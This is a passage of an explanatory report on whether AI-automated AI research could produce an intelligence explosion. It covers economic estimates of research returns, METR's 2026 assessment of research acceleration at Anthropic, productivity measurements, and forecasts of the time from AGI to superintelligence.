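The capability returns take more steps to estimate, because outsiders don't know which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do. About 46 percent of the growth in time horizons comes from better software,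 and only that part would continue with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli adjusts for σ and gets capability returns of 3.45.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence, which is poor. The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle to an explosion. Its returns were lower than those of capability in 80 percent of the simulations. Efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37 percent, compared with 7 percent for capability alone.

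Estimates of efficiency progress also vary widely. One of Tadepalli's four sources puts it at about 9 percent a year, counting only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Another finds that the compute needed to run a model that achieves a given score on science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

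The capability figure looks more reliable by comparison, but it relies on extrapolating from METR's tasks, which take a person hours at most, to research that includes projects lasting months. With the growth in chips included, Tadepalli's inputs imply that the share of research work only people can do falls by about 92 percent a year. That seems too fast if some tasks are hard for reasons other than their length, such as having no quick way to tell whether the work is good.

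Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute used for experiments and includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli says it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent an explosion. The omission probably makes both returns look too high, because some of the past progress attributed to researchers came from having more chips. Ho and Whitfill counted compute as well as staff at OpenAI, and calculated that research inputs grew at a rate of about 1.15 a year. With that number in place of 0.86, the capability returns are still about 2.6, but the efficiency returns fall to 0.80, and progress fades.

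The model also leaves out factors that could make the speedup larger. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as higher efficiency on that task. It also can't describe a company where AI does all the research, which would remove the second ceiling.

### Faster research outside software

If chips limit software research, AI might help by improving the chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when AI automates research in several fields at once and each field's discoveries help the others. Higher economic output also pays for more research.

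Progress in two fields can accelerate when each helps the other, even if either field would slow down alone. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in software lets researchers find software improvements 6 percent faster and chip improvements 5 percent faster, while a 10 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 6 percent and software research by 5 percent. To keep growing at the same percentage rate, a field that is 10 percent further along has to advance 10 percent faster. If only software improves, software research speeds up by just 6 percent, so its growth rate falls. If chips also improve by 10 percent, research in both fields speeds up by 11 percent, so both growth rates rise.

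In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5 percent of research elsewhere, leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

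Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, judged from qualitative arguments, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, since new chips need factories, so they raise the chance of eventual acceleration but not of a takeoff lasting a few months.

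Other economists expect hard-to-automate tasks to matter much more. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that economic growth won't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

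Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate the size of this limit in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. If AI did everything that software does now with infinite productivity, total output would rise by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, and by less at the 0.3 they prefer. Infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, including office work, would raise output by 18 percent at their preferred value. Such work makes up about a third of the economy. If people always had to do the last 5 percent of tasks, output would eventually be about 3.6 times as high, and further growth would depend on how fast people got better at those tasks.

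They also simulate continued automation. If AI follows the historical pattern, economic growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

These simulations depend on how fast machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti measured this by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By their central estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

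The weak-links argument also applies better to the economy than to AI research. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that will need people for decades include running a kindergarten and rewiring an old building, and AI companies don't need to do either to train better models. AI could become superintelligent while the economy grew only a little faster. Slow growth wouldn't make superintelligence safe. Charles Jones warns that weak links can make the risks arrive sooner than the benefits, since someone who uses AI to break one important link, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

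### Data as a limit

AI research also needs training data. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. The seriousness of this shortage depends partly on where past progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call progress in algorithms is progress in data. Some of that progress, such as filtering bad text out of a training set, can happen only once. Other research suggests that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter much less.

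Training by trial and error, which lets models produce their own data, works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers quickly. Chan and colleagues expect it to work for AI research too, because an agent can change a training method, run it, and see whether the result improved. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data could therefore let AI improve quickly in the narrow abilities that the feedback loop needs, but more slowly in the broad abilities needed for superintelligence.

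### Measurements that would separate the views

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that AI companies could measure. They could do this most directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

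The managers' answers would show whether compute is a hard limit today, but probably not much more. If labor and compute are equally important, doubling the researchers gives 41 percent more effort if σ is 1 and 47 percent more if σ is 2.58, and no manager could reliably tell the difference. Cunningham and colleagues also propose replacing the people in the randomized experiment with AI agents, which would allow much bigger changes in the amount of labor. With 100 times the labor and the same compute, effort doubles if σ is 0.5, rises tenfold if σ is 1, and about 35-fold if σ is 2.58. Repeating the experiment with increasingly large target models would test whether useful experiments have to grow with the training runs.

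Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. As AI labor gets cheaper, the share spent on experiments should rise if AI labor and experiments are complements and fall if they are substitutes. To interpret that trend, outsiders would also need to know how large the biggest training runs were, since Whitfill and Wu got their two answers from the same spending data.

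Companies could publish which parts of their research AI can do, so that estimates of human-only tasks would no longer need a long extrapolation from METR's tasks. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has already sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has released only the totals. Better figures on efficiency would help more. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with only 24 percent for knowing all five other inputs.

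## What measurements inside AI companies show

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

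### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling its access unprecedented. The access included Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no money, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

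METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

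The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index rises by roughly the same number of points each time effective compute doubles, so if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, a doubling of the index's pace would mean hundredfold growth a year.

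The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

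Including unreleased Anthropic models made a lasting acceleration look more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each of these models by when most Anthropic employees could start using it. Mowshowitz writes that from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer internal models make that argument hard to defend. However, Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change.

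METR's overall judgment also drew on the redacted evidence. Most of the team estimated about twice the earlier pace, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Even these tasks are becoming less useful as a measure, because Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many benchmarks. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the wider problem in a post for METR: the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly, and measuring them is becoming more difficult.

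### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

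Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they test far more ideas. This is still mostly people doing research with AI's help. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life".

These findings are the best evidence so far that more research labor makes AI progress faster, which the argument for a short takeoff has to assume. They also suggest that a shortage of chips hasn't prevented a large speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a bottleneck that does little harm at twice the old pace could still be serious at ten times the old pace, and Anthropic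 redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The missing evidence might not settle much, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to read it.

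Redaction had already limited what the public knew about the speed-up. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said that the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

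### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

METR's figure is a progress speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling progress would take a labor speed-up of about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

The calculation starts from the fact that better software is only one source of capability. The other is training compute, which had not been growing any faster, so software had to supply the whole acceleration. If software and compute each contributed half of the earlier progress, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

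$$0.5\times 3+0.5\times 1=2$$

If software contributed two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Software research requires both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1. Under these assumptions, if experiment compute follows its previous trend, the pace of software research rises with the square root of labor, so making research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

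Faster progress also uses up the easy gains sooner. Suppose software used to triple in quality every year and has been improving at twice that rate for six months. It is now about 1.7 times as good as it would have been at the old pace. If research gets harder in proportion to the quality of the software (a β of 1), continuing at the doubled rate takes 1.7 times as much research effort. That requires three times as much labor, so the labor speed-up has to rise from 4 to 12. If β is 0.5, it has to rise only to about 7. Cotra estimates roughly 10 and calls the figure very uncertain.

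The next table leaves out this last effect and shows how the answer depends on the way labor and experiment compute combine.

| Assumption | Labor needed for software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, σ = 1 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Labor has a weight of 0.55, σ = 1 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Labor has a weight of one third, σ = 1 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
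| Equal weights, σ = 2.58 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The weight of one third comes from OpenAI's research spending, about two thirds of which went to compute. The σ of 2.58 is the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. In the last row, even infinite labor could not quite double the pace of software research. So if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, either labor and compute are not strong complements at Anthropic's present scale, or AI has found ways to get much more out of each experiment.

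The result depends even more on the measured acceleration. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, software has to improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes about 2.6 times the labor. If progress is 3 times as fast, software has to improve 5 times as fast, which takes 25 times the labor. Both labor figures use equal weights and leave out the loss of easy gains. METR said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it, so its uncertainty alone gives a roughly tenfold range for the labor speed-up.

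METR's public conclusion is about training compute, so experiment compute may also have grown faster than before. If Anthropic had twice as many chips for experiments as it would have had at its earlier growth rate, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would fall to between 2 and 4.5. The inference would also be weaker if AI had mainly helped with the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, because scores could then rise quickly without an equally large improvement in software overall.

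Cotra compares a labor speed-up of 10 to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, so they do everything ten times as fast, including reading and talking. This is different from each researcher having the output of a team of ten. If λ, the returns to parallel work, were 0.5, Anthropic would need a hundred times as many employees to get the same speed-up. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough.

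### Why self-reports mislead

Cotra points out that a tenfold labor speed-up is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, their average answer was a roughly twelvefold speed-up from the company's best internal model. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In March, the median answer in an Anthropic staff survey was a fourfold speed-up.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains how much even a fourfold speed-up would mean. Anthropic would have to value having its AI no more and no less than having no AI but technical employees who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. Employees surveyed about their productivity may be thinking only of the tasks they give to AI.

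METR had already shown that such impressions can be wrong. Between February and June 2025, it asked experienced open-source developers to work on tasks from their own projects and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

That result is out of date for today's models. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect.

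Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warn that even these estimates are unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers a lot, so the trial underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure how long a task took when developers had several agents working at once.

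In 2025, the developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. An error of that size would lower the employees' estimate of 12 only to about 8, but there is no reason to expect the same error from different people using much better AI. The trial is a warning mainly because the developers were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all.

Surveys can also be too reassuring. In February 2026, Anthropic used one to support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

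### What eight times as much code implies

Lines of code can be counted without relying on people's impressions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers added eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much producing eight times as much code speeds up research labor. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI hasn't helped with anything else, the labor speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This estimate depends very little on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have shifted time to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce that much code. If code is a good substitute, they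 would now spend most of their time coding, so AI must have made it only about 5 times as fast. In both cases, the labor speed-up is between 2.7 and 3.

Whether the new code is as useful as the old matters more. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they used AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the labor speed-up falls to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. METR's staff, for example, have made web pages for watching their agents and redone all of a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

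Under Cotra's assumptions, 2.5 times the labor would make software improve about 1.6 times as fast and total progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is at the low end of what METR thought possible. Kwa's estimate covers only code and an earlier quarter, so AI may also have helped with other work, or it may have improved a lot by October. If neither is true, the index may overstate the acceleration, or research may need less labor than Cotra assumes.

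Kwa also estimated that doubling the pace of research would take only 3.5 times the labor, compared with Cotra's estimate of 10 times to double the pace of capabilities progress. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Kwa's is for research alone, and doubling the pace of research doesn't double total progress if training compute keeps growing at the old rate. Kwa's estimate also leaves out the fact that faster research uses up the easy gains sooner, and it gives labor slightly more weight than compute.

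### Whether the companies measure the same thing

Anthropic also estimates that Claude did 26 percent of the company's research work in August with only high-level supervision (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from 1 percent in March. If that 26 percent took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps people with much of the rest, so the 26 percent figure could be a poor guide to the speed-up.

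By contrast, Decrypt (2026) reported in October, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

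FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, notes that Google DeepMind has two warning levels for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it, and that the company's documentation for the same model lists both as not reached.

In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

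GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, but these tasks measure what a model can do, not how fast research is moving. The company's research could already be much faster by the time AI can do all of them.

| What the figure describes | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | Rises 1.9 times as fast | Its rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Anthropic's research pace, by its own estimate in August | Just below 2 times | The pace without AI |
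| Anthropic's research work led by Claude | 26% | All of its research work |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | Steady rise | Its own earlier rate |
| Google DeepMind's code changes that need no person to steer or contribute | About 12% | All of its code changes |

Anthropic's figure of 26 and Google DeepMind's figure of 12 don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated, because a piece of research work is not the same as a code change. Many small code changes may also matter less than one decision about what to train. The two capability indexes are more comparable, but each company uses its own.

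Comparing today's pace with an earlier one also doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the pace might have changed without AI. Suppose research was getting harder, so that progress would have slowed by a third without AI, and AI made it 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The two effects would cancel, and the index would rise at its old rate. Google DeepMind's steady index is therefore compatible with Kavukcuoglu's remark but doesn't confirm it. METR's estimate has the same limitation. If Anthropic's progress would have slowed without AI, AI contributed more than the measured acceleration.

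In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people invented it without help from AI. But reasoning models probably don't explain METR's result, because they appeared well before October 2025 and were already contributing to the pace of progress before then.

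### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, the pace may keep rising or may level off at the new rate. To study the difference, Cunningham and colleagues define "self-sustaining acceleration" as occurring when AI systems are enough to make progress in AI capabilities accelerate, even if the number of researchers, the amount of training compute, and all other inputs stop growing. They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement" because people use the latter for anything from slight feedback to full automation.

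Their condition multiplies the three links of the feedback loop:

$$\text{returns to research effort}\times\text{research gained from capability}\times\text{capability gained from efficiency}>1$$

Each factor measures how strongly a percentage change in one quantity affects the next. The calibration sets r to 1, so the product of the other two factors must be at least 1. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 9 percent to research productivity, but it would have to add 15 percent, so the loop has about 60 percent of the required strength.

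That distance depends heavily on r. If r is 2.1, the highest value implied by the estimates they cite, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, and the loop is already strong enough. If r is 0.4, the lowest value, the threshold is almost 40 percent a point, and current systems are far below it.

The 9 percent figure is based on self-reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it has the usual problems of such data. It is also an average over a period in which the gain was probably rising, and Cunningham and colleagues calculated it before METR published its assessment. If the labor speed-up is near 10, the gain per point is probably higher now.

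METR's result doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the company kept adding people and chips throughout. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that AI can improve rapidly without amplifying its own progress, and can also start to amplify it before anyone sees an acceleration. Its model uses a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. If the number is 0.6, an initial gain of 10 points leads to 6 more in the next development cycle, then 3.6 and 2.2, and the total approaches 25. If it is 1.1, the later gains are 11, 12.1 and 13.3, and they keep growing. In the first two cycles, the difference might be hard to distinguish from the effect of new chips or a good idea.

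Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks. They were least sure how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms as it becomes more capable. Anthropic has data on this, but the company redacted some material, including METR's estimates of its algorithmic progress.

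## How long the step from AGI to superintelligence might take

To predict how long takeoff will last, a forecaster has to estimate how far superintelligence lies beyond AGI, usually in years of progress at some familiar pace, and how much faster than that pace AI will progress. A doubling of progress at one company is not enough to make that prediction. Published forecasts differ on both estimates and on when takeoff starts and ends.

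### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

Davidson's 2023 report was mostly about the years before AGI. Davidson gave even odds that AI would go from readily automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them in less than three years. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would then supply so much research labor that the step to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless people chose to go slower.

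The model behind Davidson's report put AGI in 2040, which now looks late. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, Davidson's model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The guess that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year is still untested, and the AI Futures Project notes that Davidson never claimed the model was good at describing what happens after AI takes over the research.

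The same group had published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the timing in *Takeoff Forecast*. They start from a "superhuman coder", which programs as well as an AI company's best coder but 30 times as fast, and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher. Superintelligence meets a similar standard on every cognitive task.

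For each step, they guessed how long people would need without AI's help or extra chips, and how much AI would speed up software progress.

| Step | Years people alone would need | Speed-up of software progress | Time between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5, rising to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25, rising to 250 | 4 months |
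| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250, rising to 2,000 | 5 months |

The 19 years of human work in the second step would take nine months at 25 times human speed and four weeks at 250 times. The forecast falls between the two because the speed-up rises during the step. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that writing code goes about 100 times as fast, but the first speed-up is only fivefold because people still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

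In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, superintelligence arrives about 13 months after the superhuman coder, but a system that can only write code isn't AGI. The median dates for the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence are nine months apart. The 80 percent interval for how long the last step would take humans runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder, to some time after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

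In December 2025, the group replaced this forecast with a model that has a slower median. The new model centers on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. After AI takes over the research, each doubling of its speed-up can take less time than the last, even without more chips, if AI's taste improves quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With Lifland's median settings, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. Successive doublings still got faster in 38 percent of the new model's simulations. In the older model, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the one before.

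Lifland thought a fast takeoff was somewhat more likely than the model's results implied. He put the chance of AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence at 30 percent in under a year and 60 percent in under three. The model's figures were 26 and 43 percent, but they excluded AI's help with making chips and with the rest of the economy. In the model with Lifland's settings, going from AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, a somewhat higher bar than AGI, to superintelligence took about a year and a half. Lifland's own guess was six months to a year if such AI arrived in 2027.

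The group's dates have shifted considerably since then. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence.

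After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. They now think AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. For the time to superintelligence, they cite a toy model by Davidson that gives about a year, provided better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

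Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had already warned that such models can be fragile. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one parameter that controls whether the length of tasks AI can do grows ever faster could move the predicted date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

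Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation from the present, rather than from AGI, implies superintelligence within a year. Figures from Lifland and colleagues show how such an extrapolation might work. They estimate that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November, and in one version of their forecast they assume 1.2 times in May. The extra progress due to AI would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would be almost ten times as fast by November 2027, and the year would contain about four years' worth of progress at the old pace. However, two uncertain figures are a poor basis for extrapolation, and four years of progress may not be enough to reach superintelligence.

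Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, forecasts how much AI progress would fit into a year, so it doesn't need to define where superintelligence begins. It gives about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress means the total made in a year at recent rates, including the contribution of new chips, but the explosion would have to achieve it through software alone.

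| Forecast | Start | End | Speed-up | Limits included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | From AGI's research labor | Harder ideas, supply of chips | Under a year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Software progress 5 to 2,000 times as fast | Harder ideas, no growth in training compute | About a year |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | AI does all AI research | None fixed | An initial jump, then depends on r | Harder ideas, duplicated work, a ceiling on software gains | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in a year, 20% of over 10 |
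| Lifland's odds, AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI does all coding | Superintelligence | Depends on research taste | Harder ideas, experiment compute, limits of intelligence | 30% under a year, 60% under three |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Anthropic's current AI | Superintelligence | Progress already doubled, and compounding | None that stops the compounding | Under a year |

Several of these forecasts are close to a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasts aren't independent. Davidson contributed to two of the five rows, Kokotajlo and Lifland to two others, and both of them commented on Cotra's post before it was published. Minimum development times like those Ord describes, or Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, would lengthen most of these estimates.

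### How far better software could go

A software explosion could start fast and still stop short of superintelligence, because any stock of chips can do only so much, even with perfect software. The distance to that limit matters as much as how quickly AI approaches it.

Suppose the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. All the doublings together would take

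$$1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots = 5\ \text{months}.$$

The table shows when this explosion would reach ceilings of different heights. It converts gains into years of progress using Genewein and colleagues' estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

| Largest possible gain from software | Equivalent progress at recent rates | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 3 years | 4.5 months |
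| A millionfold | 6 years | 4.9 months |
| Ten-billionfold | 10 years | 5.0 months |

For the first four months, an observer couldn't tell the three cases apart by their pace. They end within about two weeks of one another, but the largest gain is ten million times the smallest. In practice, progress would probably slow near the ceiling, because the remaining improvements would be harder to find.

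Once software gains run out, further progress would depend on chips. Suppose superintelligence requires a millionfold gain in effective compute and software can supply only a thousandfold. The first thousandfold would take four and a half months. If better chips and higher spending keep adding a factor of 3.75 a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate they do now, the remaining thousandfold would take more than five years. AI might shorten that by speeding up chip production, but it would still depend on factories to make the chips.

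Nobody knows how much software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. The distance to that ceiling is one of four main inputs to Davidson and Houlden's model, along with the initial speed-up, r and the returns to parallel work. To estimate it, Davidson asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. Davidson later called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that a much wider range would be reasonable. A wider range would put more probability on very large intelligence explosions, but it would also have to allow for a lower ceiling.

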